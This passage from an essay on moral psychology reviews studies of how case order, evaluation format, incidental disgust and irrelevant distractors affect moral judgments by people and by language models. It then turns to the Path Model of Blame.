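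A larger study suggests that the reverse influence exists but is weak. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, asked 1,418 people with graduate degrees to rate two cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither. Everyone rated Switch. Half also rated Push, and the other half rated Drop, in which pulling a lever drops a person into the path of a runaway boxcar.

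| Case | Average when rated first | Average when rated second | Size of difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Push and Drop seemed slightly less bad after Switch, but the rating of Switch shifted by a full point, from the good side of the midpoint to just on the bad side.

Leloup and colleagues describe how the psychologists Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann explain this imbalance. In Push, the five clearly can't be saved without killing the man. In Switch, a reader can imagine that the diverted trolley might stop before it hits anyone, so the case is more open to interpretation. On this account, a clear case in which most people reject the action can lower approval in an ambiguous case in which most people accept it, but judgments of clear cases don't change. The small shift in Push counts against the claim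 that they don't change at all, but not against the idea that judgments of ambiguous cases change more.

### Lying to a friend and lying to a stranger

Order effects also occur in more ordinary cases. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron (1996), which Demaree-Cotton describes, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda that has done 40,000 miles. He knows that a third of the cars made that year break down at 50,000 miles because of a manufacturing defect. When Kathy asks which year had the defect, he lies and says 1983, and she buys the car.

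Participants read three versions, in which Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. After each one they rated Nick's behaviour on a scale from "morally neutral" to "the most immoral thing a person could do". Of those who started with the stranger and ended with the friend, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. Of those who read the versions in the opposite order, only 66% did.

Haidt and Baron found similar gaps for other distinctions. 80% rated a harmful act as worse than a harmful omission when the omission came first, compared with 50% when the act came first. 78% judged a person in authority more harshly than a subordinate when the subordinate came first, compared with 56% when the person in authority came first.

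In all these pairs, and in the trolley cases, people were more likely to judge the two cases differently if they started with the one that usually seems less bad. One possible reason is that friendship makes a lie look worse, but lack of friendship doesn't look like an excuse. Someone who has already condemned Nick for lying to a friend may see no reason to go easier on him for lying to a stranger.

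The pattern is not universal. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) included a pair of cases about taking oxygen from someone and failing to give it. According to Demaree-Cotton's table of their results, 29% of philosophers rated the two as equally bad when the omission came first, and 17% did when the act came first.

### Order effects in professional philosophers

Philosophers often argue from judgments about imagined cases. Horvath and Wiegmann recount that some philosophers dismissed the early experiments because nearly all the participants were laypeople, and experts might do better. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this reply directly by comparing professional philosophers with two groups of non-philosophers. The cases concerned acts and omissions, moral luck, and the difference between killing someone as a means and as a side effect. The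 order of the cases affected judgments by a similar amount in all three groups.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study gave the experts a good chance to improve. It used famous cases, and 497 of the participants had a graduate degree in philosophy, nearly all of them a PhD. A random half of the participants were asked to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. A philosopher who reads Switch and follows those instructions can probably guess that something like Push is coming.

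None of this reduced the order effect. It was about the same size in philosophers as in other academics, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference. Philosophers who said they had expertise on these cases, or had already held a stable opinion about them, were no less affected. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The gap was smaller among the other philosophers (42% and 52%), but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

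The participants who were told to reflect spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. They were also less likely to rate the two cases the same (39% did, compared with 54% of the others), so thinking longer apparently changed their judgments, but it didn't make them less dependent on order. A minute and a half is not much reflection by a philosopher's standards, though, and people who have written books about the trolley problem might be less affected by order.

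### Whether an earlier case can teach the judge something

Schwitzgebel and Cushman call the order effect a bias because they assume that philosophers would not endorse it on reflection. But some order effects are defensible. Suppose a student judges Switch first and concludes that one should always save the greater number. Push then gives her a counterexample, so she adopts a narrower principle. Another student starts with Push, concludes that one may not kill an innocent person to save others, and then has to ask whether acting in Switch breaks the same rule. In both cases the earlier judgment gave the student a reason to look at the later case differently, which could be legitimate by the evidence test because the first case may be good evidence about which features matter.

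But if the two students started with similar beliefs and the change comes from learning, they should hold the same view once they have considered both cases. Probability theory has the same requirement. The order in which someone learns A and B may affect what she thinks along the way, but the probability she should give a hypothesis H after learning both is the same in either order: P(H | A, B) = P(H | B, A).

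The trolley results appear at first to fail this requirement. Of the people who rated Push and Switch, 24% gave both the same rating when Switch came first and 45% did when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first. Everyone in each comparison had read the same two cases.

But participants rated the first case before they had seen the second, so the first rating can't reflect anything they learned from the comparison. The second ratings are fairer to use because people gave them with both cases in mind. They averaged 5.2 for Push and 4.2 for Switch, compared with 5.5 and 3.2 when each came first. This comparison is approximate because the averages for Switch include people who saw Drop instead of Push. Seeing the other case first lowered the rating for Push and raised the rating for Switch, as one would expect if people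 had learned that the two acts were more alike than they had thought. If so, the people who started with Switch should want to go back and rate it as worse, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't ask them to rate it again. The car-sale experiment has the same problem, since participants rated each version immediately after reading it.

Questions asked after all the cases are a better test. At the end of both studies, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. In 2012, 62% of philosophers accepted it if they had seen the side-effect cases first, and 46% if they had seen them last. We would expect this if people chose a principle to fit the verdicts they had already given. But in 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no clear difference.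 The later study differed in several ways, including the instructions to reflect and some unrelated questions in between, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does leave us without dependable evidence that order changes which principles philosophers accept.

Another result from the 2015 study is harder to explain as learning. Push and Drop both involve using someone's death as a means, so people should learn the same thing about the doctrine from either case. Yet 60% of the non-philosophers who had seen Push accepted the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had seen Drop. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest people were reacting to the physical contact in Push and then used the doctrine as a convenient explanation. Philosophers showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance.

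The study also included two cases modelled on the disease problem, one about lives saved and the other about lives lost. On the case they read first, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about lives saved and 79% when it was about deaths. On the case read second, the published coefficients imply that roughly 60% of all participants chose the gamble under either wording. The rates could have converged because participants compared the two wordings, or because about half of them simply repeated their first choice.

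The cleanest test is to vary the order of facts within a single story and ask for one verdict at the end. Leloup and colleagues did this with 37 students and 64 short stories. In one, Steve puts a heavy box on a shelf above Nathan. Some participants first learned whether Steve expected the shelf to break and then whether it did, and others learned these facts in the opposite order. Both groups then assigned Steve 0 to 6 punishment tokens.

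The fact participants learned last had slightly more influence. When the agent meant harm, participants gave 3.86 tokens on average if they learned of the intention last and 3.74 if they learned of it first. When nobody was hurt, they gave 1.69 if they learned this last and 1.86 if they learned it first. By comparison, the average rose from 0.89 when the agent meant no harm to 3.80 when the agent did. The order of the facts therefore made little difference, even though participants had only four seconds to answer. In a second experiment, judgments about punishment depended on whether participants had already been asked how wrong the act was, but judgments of wrongness didn't depend on the order of the two questions.

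An order effect therefore becomes a mistake if it persists after the judge has considered everything and had a chance to revise. To test for this in trolley cases, researchers would have to let people rate both cases again at the end.

### Two medical treatments on the same page

Another way to avoid order effects is to show people both options before asking for any verdict, which psychologists call joint evaluation. In separate evaluation, each person sees only one option, and in sequential evaluation, each person sees both, one at a time. But joint evaluation can also change what people give weight to.

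Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, studied this with programs for treating a fictitious cancer. In each of nine pairs, one program saved a larger percentage of patients but left them with an unpleasant symptom, such as eczema or migraines. The other saved a smaller percentage but relieved the symptom. Participants rated the programs either in pairs or one at a time, judging how ethical it was to fund each.

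People who saw the programs one at a time rated the two kinds equally on average. People who saw them in pairs rated the more effective program as more ethical (d = 0.49). For the eczema pair, both programs averaged 5.9 when people saw them one at a time. When people saw them together, the program that saved more patients averaged 6.7 and the one that relieved the eczema averaged 5.3.

Lemli and Landy predicted a full reversal, in which people would favor symptom relief when they saw the programs one at a time and survival when they saw them in pairs. Instead, they found that a tie became a preference. They compared joint evaluation with sequential evaluation rather than separate evaluation, where they expected any effect to be stronger. About half of the 249 participants failed a comprehension check and were excluded, but including them gave much the same result.

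Their explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Most people know that migraines are bad, but they can't tell whether a given survival rate is good for this cancer until they see another rate. If so, joint evaluation passes the evidence test, because people learn something they need to know from seeing the second program. I doubt that this fully explains the result, because people in the sequential condition also saw all the programs and could learn the usual range of survival rates as they went along. Perhaps the comparison affected people's judgments less by informing them than by changing what they paid attention to.

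Lemli and Landy did find a reversal when they changed the task instead. In a matching task, they left one program's survival rate blank and asked what it would have to be for the two programs to be equally ethical. Suppose program A saves 84% of patients, and a participant says program B, which relieves the symptom, would have to save 82% to be equally ethical. If B actually saves 80%, her answer implies that A is better, but she might still choose B when asked directly.

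In one study, 138 students completed the matching task and, about two weeks before or after, either rated the same programs or chose between them. Leaving out ties, they favored the more effective program 59% of the time in matching and 44% of the time in rating or choosing, so the majority preference changed with the task. In an earlier study with different people in each task, most people favored the more effective program in both (85% and 60%).

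In the student study, 33% of responses to the pair involving chest pain switched from favoring survival in matching to favoring symptom relief in the other task, and 14% switched the other way. If random changes are equally common in both directions, about 28 of the total 47 percentage points are noise, and the task accounts for the other 19. Students who scored higher on a short test of analytic thinking reversed somewhat less often in the predicted direction.

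The three tasks involve the same comparison, so the reversals fail the same-facts test. It is harder to say which answer to keep because, as Lemli and Landy point out, there may be no "true" preference behind the different answers, or no way of knowing which task reveals it. They also suggest that a hospital could make doctors and patients focus on survival by presenting treatments together, or on suffering by presenting them one at a time.

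That possibility complicates the reflection test, because a side-by-side view is not neutral if it makes numbers more prominent than pain. The same difficulty arises when people compare a lucky agent with an unlucky one. I still think the side-by-side view is usually better, because a judge who sees both options can at least notice that she is treating them inconsistently. But she should also check that she hasn't forgotten something that seemed important when she considered each option alone.

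### The order of options in language models

The order of two cases can affect a language model's judgments only if both appear in the same conversation. But the order of the options within a single question can still affect its answer.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They gave each model two one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour, labelled 1 and 2, and asked which was morally worse. Each of the six sets had seven acts, one for each of seven moral principles, which gave 21 pairs per set. One set included a woman who swerves to run over a squirrel, a morgue employee who eats pizza off a dead body, and a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman. Every model saw every pair in both orders.

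The researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as the start of its reply, rather than sampling answers, so none of the differences below come from random draws.

The researchers tested whether the choices were transitive, meaning that if a model treats A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it also treats A as worse than C. If it doesn't, no ranking of the acts from worst to least bad can describe its choices. The most lenient test required a single ranking that the model followed with a probability of at least one half on every pair. Of the 60 combinations of model, set and order, 36 passed.

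That is far better than chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choices among seven acts are transitive. But the preferences were often weak. Only 8 of the 60 passed when the required probability was 90%, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

A third test allowed a model to judge as if it picked one of several rankings for each comparison. If a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, every ranking it uses must place A as worse than C, so to pass it must still always judge A worse than C. In general, the probability of judging A worse than B, plus that of judging B worse than C, minus that of judging A worse than C, can't exceed 1. Only 13 of the 60 passed.

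Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or the particular violations of transitivity, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with no change in three of its six sets. In the squirrel set, the swap moved the woman who ran over the squirrel from worst to second-least bad in Grok's ranking, and the man who cancelled his date from second-least bad to worst.

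The figure of 26 out of 30 includes some trivial changes, because a ranking can change when a single probability moves from 51% to 49%. Grok's near-total reversal is not trivial, and it points to a weakness in the transitivity test. If an experimenter always lists the seven acts in the same sequence when forming pairs, a model that picks whichever act comes first will produce a perfectly transitive ranking without comparing the acts. Swapping the options in each pair will then reverse the ranking.

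This dependence on order fails all three tests used here. The two acts stay the same, the order the experimenter chose gives no information about them, and nobody would defend a verdict by saying that the squirrel case came first.

Averaging can hide the problem. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all six sets and both orders, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, all with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Wasson and colleagues call this an artifact, because the average rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the rankings those models gave in individual sets. I think that is partly too harsh, since averaging the two orders of the same pair is a sensible way to cancel a preference for one position. Averaging over different acts is harder to justify, because human raters had judged the examples of physical harm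 to be more serious than those of disloyalty in every set. The shared ranking may therefore reflect how bad the particular acts were rather than which principle they violated.

All five models answered without reasoning first, because the method needs the probabilities of the answer's first word. Reasoning might make their choices more consistent. Without it, if someone asks one of these models only once which of two acts is worse, the answer may depend on which act she mentions first.

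## The judge's mood, surroundings and unrelated details

Unlike the order in which someone presents two cases, the smell of the room, the taste of a drink and a story about a stranger's breakfast have no connection with the case being judged. Almost nobody thinks they should affect a verdict. Researchers disagree mainly about whether they do, and how much.

### Disgust and harsher judgments

Psychologists have studied how unrelated emotions affect moral judgment mostly by using disgust. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) explains why. Anger usually comes with the belief that somebody has done wrong, so angry people may judge harshly because of that belief rather than the anger itself. But people can feel disgust at insects or rotting food without blaming anyone. If this kind of disgust made their moral judgments harsher, it would support the view of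 psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt, who argued in 2001 that emotional reactions directly cause moral judgments and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards.

A feeling is incidental if its cause has nothing to do with the case. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* recounts that Wheatley and Haidt induced disgust by hypnotic suggestion, and that Schnall and colleagues used dirty surroundings. Both teams reported more severe judgments of moral transgressions. In 2008, Schnall and colleagues also reported the effect when they used a bad smell.

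In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz tested whether taste affects moral judgment. They gave 57 people a drink of Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive aid), sweet punch or water, and then asked how wrong six acts were, including a man cooking and eating his dead dog and a politician condemning corruption while taking bribes. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, a later attempt by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues to repeat the experiment, reports that people who drank the bitters in the original study judged the acts more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09) or punch (d = 1.22).

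These effects are very large, but the groups were very small. After Eskine and colleagues excluded three people who had guessed the hypothesis, 15 remained in the bitters group, 18 in the punch group and 21 in the water group. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the bitters and water groups runs from about 0.4 to 1.8. With groups of that size, a difference below about 0.7 would not have been statistically significant, so any effect the experiment detected was bound to look large.

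Landy and Goodwin gathered all the experiments they could find, published or not, that induced incidental disgust before or during a moral judgment task. The average effect across 50 studies was d = 0.11, and it was strongest when tastes or smells induced the disgust. In the earlier example of Maya's blame ratings, an effect of 0.11 would be about a sixth of a point. Journals appeared to have favored positive results, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the average fell to −0.01. They consider even 0.11 an upper limit because many of the experiments had confounds. The effect of positive and negative wording also shrank after this kind of correction, but it did not disappear.

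Ghelfi and colleagues then pooled 11 repetitions of the taste experiment from eight universities in the United States and Europe. The 1,137 participants read the same six stories after drinking bitters, a sweet drink or water. The average effects were smaller than in the original, some went in the opposite direction, and all the confidence intervals included zero. In a second analysis, people who drank the bitters judged more harshly than those who drank water, but not more harshly than those who had the sweet drink. Disgust doesn't explain that pattern well, since it should have made the bitters group judge more harshly than both other groups.

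Eskine and colleagues had also found a larger effect in political conservatives (d = 2.21) than in liberals (d = 0.74). Ghelfi and colleagues found no clear effect in either group, though their sample included only 142 conservatives.

Little evidence now supports the claim that incidental disgust makes moral judgments noticeably harsher, though a very small effect could still exist. With about 380 people per group, the replication had a good chance of detecting a d of 0.2. Researchers would need about 1,300 people per group to have the same chance of detecting a d of 0.11.

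The average may also hide real effects on some people. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* reports that pictures of disgusted faces moved people in different directions depending on how easily disgusted they were. If some people become harsher and others more lenient, the average could be near zero even though many judgments change, as in the disease problem. This would explain why disgust made judgments milder in some experiments. However, the two groups would have to balance almost perfectly for the average to be zero.

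Even if disgust does affect moral judgment, physical discomfort may affect it as much. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offenses with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely, particularly when the offenses were moderate. In a second study, the imitation vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for violations of purity than for other offenses, and the ice water had the opposite effect.

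People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.23 in data from 72,443 people, so how easily people are disgusted accounts for about 5% of the variation in harshness. The correlation doesn't show that a bad smell changes anyone's verdict. Landy and Goodwin point out that strict standards could instead lead to more disgust, because people who hold them may notice unwashed bodies and dog mess more often. Political conservatism could also contribute to both disgust and harshness.

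### Feelings that the case itself causes

A reader's disgust at the man who ate his dog comes from the case itself. By the evidence test, it can properly affect her verdict only if it is good evidence of something morally relevant.

Landy and Goodwin separate three claims about disgust and moral judgment. The first is that judging an act wrong produces disgust, the second is that disgust makes a judgment harsher, and the third is that disgust alone can make a neutral act seem wrong. In *Emotion and moral judgment*, Avramova and Inbar draw a similar distinction for emotions in general. They regard the claim that emotions follow from moral judgments as the least controversial.

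Some evidence supports that first claim. In one experiment, people who had just read about a moral violation were more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving". But in everyday speech "disgust" also covers anger, so they may have been angry rather than disgusted. According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, researchers may agree on little more than that people talk about disgust when discussing some moral violations and sometimes feel it.

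A feeling that results from a judgment can't be further evidence for it. Suppose someone decides that Maya wronged Tom by breaking a promise, grows angry, and then blames her more because she seems to deserve such anger. He has counted the broken promise twice. The anger might still be useful if it leads him to reread the story and notice something he had missed, but any change in his verdict should then be based on what he noticed.

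A feeling that comes before a moral judgment could be evidence of wrongdoing, depending on what causes it. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, anger was the emotion most strongly associated with judging an act immoral. Disgust mostly followed signs of possible infection, even when the act was good, as when a nurse changed an elderly patient's soiled sheets. When the researchers separated immorality from exposure to infection, the link between immorality and disgust largely disappeared. It was statistically significant for 5.5% of individual participants, close to the 5% expected by chance. The study used only a few written scenarios, but it suggests that disgust is a poor guide to wrongdoing.

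Disgust can also come from a fact about the case that is irrelevant to the judgment. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* concerns disgust at the person being judged. If a juror is harsher on a defendant because his open sores disgust her, the defendant is the source of her disgust, but his sores are not evidence of what he did.

The man who ate his dog is harder to classify. People who think that only harm can make an act wrong will see the reader's disgust as a distraction. Others think that some harmless acts are degrading, and that disgust can reveal this. Both would ignore the smell of the room, but they disagree about which facts matter, and experiments on disgust can't settle that. (Vivid descriptions of a victim's suffering raise a separate problem, because the suffering clearly does matter.)

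### Emotional stories before a moral question

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added unrelated material to language models' prompts. They used 30 short texts and 30 images, which they call moral distractors. A third of each were positive, a third neutral and a third negative, according to people's ratings in earlier research.

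In one positive text, you wake up rested and read the newspaper over breakfast. In a neutral one, you untangle an elaborate hairdo. In a negative one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. Shaw and colleagues left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because these might really excuse someone from their usual duties. They began the scenario that followed with "Later" to separate it from the story.

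They tested four models, GPT-4.1 and three much smaller ones with 3 or 4 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the models chose which of two actions to take in each scenario. Some scenarios had a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. Others were dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide.

Shaw and colleagues recorded the probability of each answer, as Wasson and colleagues did, and then calculated

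P = p(follows the rule) / (p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule)),

where the rule is one of ten ordinary moral rules, such as "do not kill" or "do not break your promises". If a model gives a probability of 0.60 to helping the victim, 0.20 to ignoring them and the remaining 0.20 to other replies, P is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. They averaged the results over both orders of the options.

These are the average values of P in the scenarios with a clearly better option:

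| Model | No added text | Positive text | Neutral text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues describe the fall for Llama as over 30%. In these averages it is 29.7 percentage points, or about 31% of the starting value. Neutral text alone lowered Llama's average by 20.5 points, so more than two thirds of the fall came from adding a story of any kind. Extra text seems to have disrupted Llama's answers as much as its mood influenced them. Qwen3's results are better evidence that emotional tone matters, since neutral text raised its average slightly and negative text lowered it by 12 points. For GPT-4.1, the effect of negative text was statistically clear but only one point.

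In the dilemmas, negative text lowered every model's average by less than five points. Shaw and colleagues tested images on two small models, and the images had weaker effects than text.

The lower averages may not reflect changes in moral judgment. The story happens to "you", and the question is what "you" would do, so a model might treat it as a request to predict how a person would behave after a bad morning. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3 reason before answering, its reasoning did include what someone was *likely* to do, and in one case it included the suggestion that an untidy roommate in the unrelated story might have put the user in a bad mood.

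Their other two experiments avoid part of this problem because the questions are about other people's behaviour. In one, models classified 500 everyday acts as good, acceptable or wrong. Qwen3's average probability of answering "wrong" was 12% with no added text, 17% after neutral text and 33% after negative text. Gemma's averages were 33%, 35% and 50%. GPT-4.1's average rose most after neutral text (from 29% to 35%) and less after negative text (to 33%), so the increase doesn't look like an effect of mood.

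The other experiment used 250 posts from the same kind of Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied. None of GPT-4.1's verdicts shifted significantly from those it gave with no added text. Negative text made Gemma more likely to say that everyone was at fault (from 0% to 7%), which fits the idea that a bad mood makes a judge harsher. But Qwen3 changed the most, and it became more lenient. Its probability of blaming the poster alone fell from 49% with no added text to 22% after neutral text and 12% after negative text, a larger and more lenient shift than Llama's. Most of the lost probability moved to the verdict that the poster was not at fault.

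Shaw and colleagues also told the models to ignore morally irrelevant context. They conclude that this instruction doesn't consistently help. It made Gemma and Llama slightly more sensitive to the negative texts, but it reduced the effect of those texts on Qwen3 from 12 points to 2. Reasoning before answering also reduced the effect on Qwen3, from 7 points to 1 on a smaller set of 50 scenarios.

Shaw and colleagues say their results mirror trends in human psychology, citing experiments in which a pleasant smell made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. But those experiments measured helping, not moral judgment, and the evidence that disgust makes people's judgments harsher is now weak. The smaller models may therefore be more sensitive to mood than people are. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories in the training data often use a bad experience to excuse bad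 behaviour. If so, the models may have learned what writers believe about moods rather than how moods affect judgment.

### Picking out what matters

A judge's verdict can change because she has overlooked something or because she has weighed it differently. Researchers can separate these causes by asking her which features of the case are morally relevant instead of asking for a verdict.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list the relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each point.

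The first experiment used 12 published cases. Four of the six models did better than the human answers at identifying relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks. The second used 12 new cases. The researchers removed morally loaded language from these and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 then did worse than people at identifying relevant features, and the other three models did about as well as people. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

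The differences were modest. Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, in which each system has a score β and the chance that system A beats system B is 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)). With the human answers at zero, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 in the second experiment, so a reader would choose its answer over the human one about 41% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in the first experiment, which corresponds to about 58%.

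In both experiments, the researchers also gave the human answers an advantage by picking the best of several for each case but using each model's first answer. The two experiments used different cases, so irrelevant detail may not explain all of the change. The models may have seen the published cases in training, and the new cases also lacked the loaded words that show which details matter.

A later study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), found more stability in newer models. It introduced MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 short cases covering five types of moral concern and four social settings. In one case, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its older relatives. Anika wants to skip the ritual and pay an agency, partly because the ritual pressures the same women into unpaid work. Her father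 says the tradition binds the family together.

The researchers made three kinds of addition to these cases:

- one of the texts from Shaw and colleagues, placed before the case
- irrelevant details within the case, such as a ticking clock and a spoon tapping a glass
- an unrelated chat between a user and a chatbot, placed earlier in the conversation

Two experts reviewed 30 of the cases with added details and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. But it is hard to guarantee that a detail is irrelevant, as the Patel case shows. One of its additions is that Anika works as a nurse, which might make her a better judge of paid care or give her family a reason to expect more help from her.

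Eight models released between February and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoned at length about each version, then listed its morally relevant features. A separate program turned each feature into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that features with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. Two features' similarity score is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The researchers matched each feature on one list to the most similar feature on the other, then averaged the scores of these matches.

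The additions significantly changed the number of features listed in 34 of 40 combinations of model and type of addition. But the content stayed similar, with average similarity scores between 0.80 and 0.86 for the eight models. Lists from two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A much smaller and older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, sometimes scored no higher on two versions of the same case than the other models did on unrelated cases, so the measure can detect a failure.

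The average similarity score might still miss a small but important change. Suppose a list has ten features, nine of which have a match at 0.87 while the tenth has nothing closer than 0.60. The average is 0.84, only 0.03 lower than if all ten matched, even if the missing feature is the one that should decide the case. Kilov and colleagues also don't report how similar the two lists are when a model answers the same clean case twice. Without that baseline for noise, a score of 0.85 could mean that the additions had no effect or a modest one.

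### Why the verdicts moved and the lists did not

The results from Shaw and colleagues and from MORPH-1K seem to conflict because they measure different things. A model can list the same considerations in the Patel case before and after a story about a drunk man, yet side with Anika the first time and her father the second. Shaw and colleagues found signs of this in their data on the Reddit posts, where the moral values that the models mentioned in their explanations hardly changed, even when the verdicts did.

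The models also differ. Shaw and colleagues found the largest shifts in models with 3 or 4 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first. MORPH-1K tested much newer and mostly far larger models that did reason, and reasoning had already removed most of the effect in Qwen3. To find out whether the newer models' verdicts are stable too, researchers would have to ask them for verdicts on the same cases with and without the additions.

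The 2025 study also tested whether the models' lists were as good as people's. MORPH-1K compares each model only with itself, so a model can give worse answers than people and still be perfectly consistent.

This matters because the argument from MORPH-1K assumes that models already identify the right features in cases without irrelevant material. Kilov and colleagues base this assumption on earlier comparisons with people. If it holds, a model whose list stays the same when irrelevant material is added must still be identifying the right features. But those comparisons used other cases and older models, and Kilov and colleagues also cite some of the same work, including their own 2025 study, as evidence of recent pessimism about models' moral competence.

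The assumption is plausible for these cases because they are easy to read. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, wrote them under instructions to include a clear moral tension. The researchers then used a dictionary that scores words for moral content to favor the clearest examples. Their 2025 study had criticized cases of this kind for pointing out many of the moral features that a model should find itself, and its second experiment removed some of those markers. In MORPH-1K, the added details leave the original wording in place, so the Patel story still states outright that the ritual pressures women into unpaid work. MORPH-1K therefore tests whether a model can still find clearly marked features among distractions.

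The method can't detect cases where the assumption is wrong. A model would score high for consistency if it overlooked the women's unpaid work in every version of the Patel story, or if it gave the same generic list each time. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient, and they recommend occasional checks on the quality of the clean answers. Someone would have to decide which features matter in order to do those checks, and the method was designed to avoid that judgment.

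## Disclosed facts about intention, knowledge and reasons

A judge should not become harsher because of a bad smell. But when she learns what someone intended, knew or had reason to do, the more likely mistake is not changing her verdict, like someone who still blamed Maya after hearing about the hospital. It is less clear how much a particular fact should change a verdict, and whether language models notice such facts.

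### How people arrive at blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe how people decide whom to blame and how much. In their "Path Model of Blame", the process starts when someone notices an event that violates a norm. The observer then asks:

1. Did a person or group cause the event? If nobody did, the observer may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame.
2. Did that agent bring it about intentionally?
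3. If it was intentional, what were the agent's reasons? Self-defence reduces blame, for example, and revenge increases it.
4. If it was unintentional, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so? The observer blames the agent only if both answers are yes.

According to most theories, people blame intentional harm more than accidental harm. This model's new claim is that an observer's judgment about intention also determines what they want to know next. For example, it makes sense to ask why Maya decided to stay at home, but not why she decided to oversleep.

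Malle and colleagues say that people ask about obligation before capacity because judging obligation usually takes less information. People already know that drivers have to avoid pedestrians, but to judge whether a particular driver could have stopped, they need details about his speed, his brakes and what he could see. There is little evidence for the role of obligation, since most experiments use stories in which the agent plainly had one.

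The order is also only a default. Someone who hears that Maya stayed at home out of spite learns the cause, the intention and the reason all at once.

Suppose a neighbour hears about Tom's missed flight one fact at a time. At first she knows only that Tom waited outside with his suitcase and never got to the airport, which is bad but gives her nobody to blame. Then she learns that Maya had promised to drive him and did not come, so now there is someone who might be to blame.

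Next she hears that Maya forgot. People don't forget things for reasons, so the neighbour asks what Maya should and could have done. Maya was obliged to come because she had promised, and she could have set an alarm, so the neighbour still blames her, though less than if she had stayed away on purpose. Then the neighbour learns that Maya had started a new medicine the day before and that it had left her badly confused. She drops most of the remaining blame, because Maya was in no state to remember anything. Finally, the neighbour learns that Maya's doctor had warned her about this. She restores some of the blame, since Maya could have phoned Tom before taking the first pill.

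If the neighbour had heard instead that Maya *decided* not to come, she would have asked why. She would have blamed Maya more if Maya had wanted to watch a football match, even more if Maya had wanted to ruin Tom's trip, and hardly at all if Maya's father had just collapsed.

Each of these facts changes the amount of blame by changing the answer to one of the model's questions. A fact that changes none of the answers, such as Maya's taste in music, should make no difference. The model therefore gives a rough test of which facts are relevant to blame, although it is meant to describe how people judge, not how they should. Malle and colleagues regard blame as systematic but fallible, and decline to call it rational or irrational.

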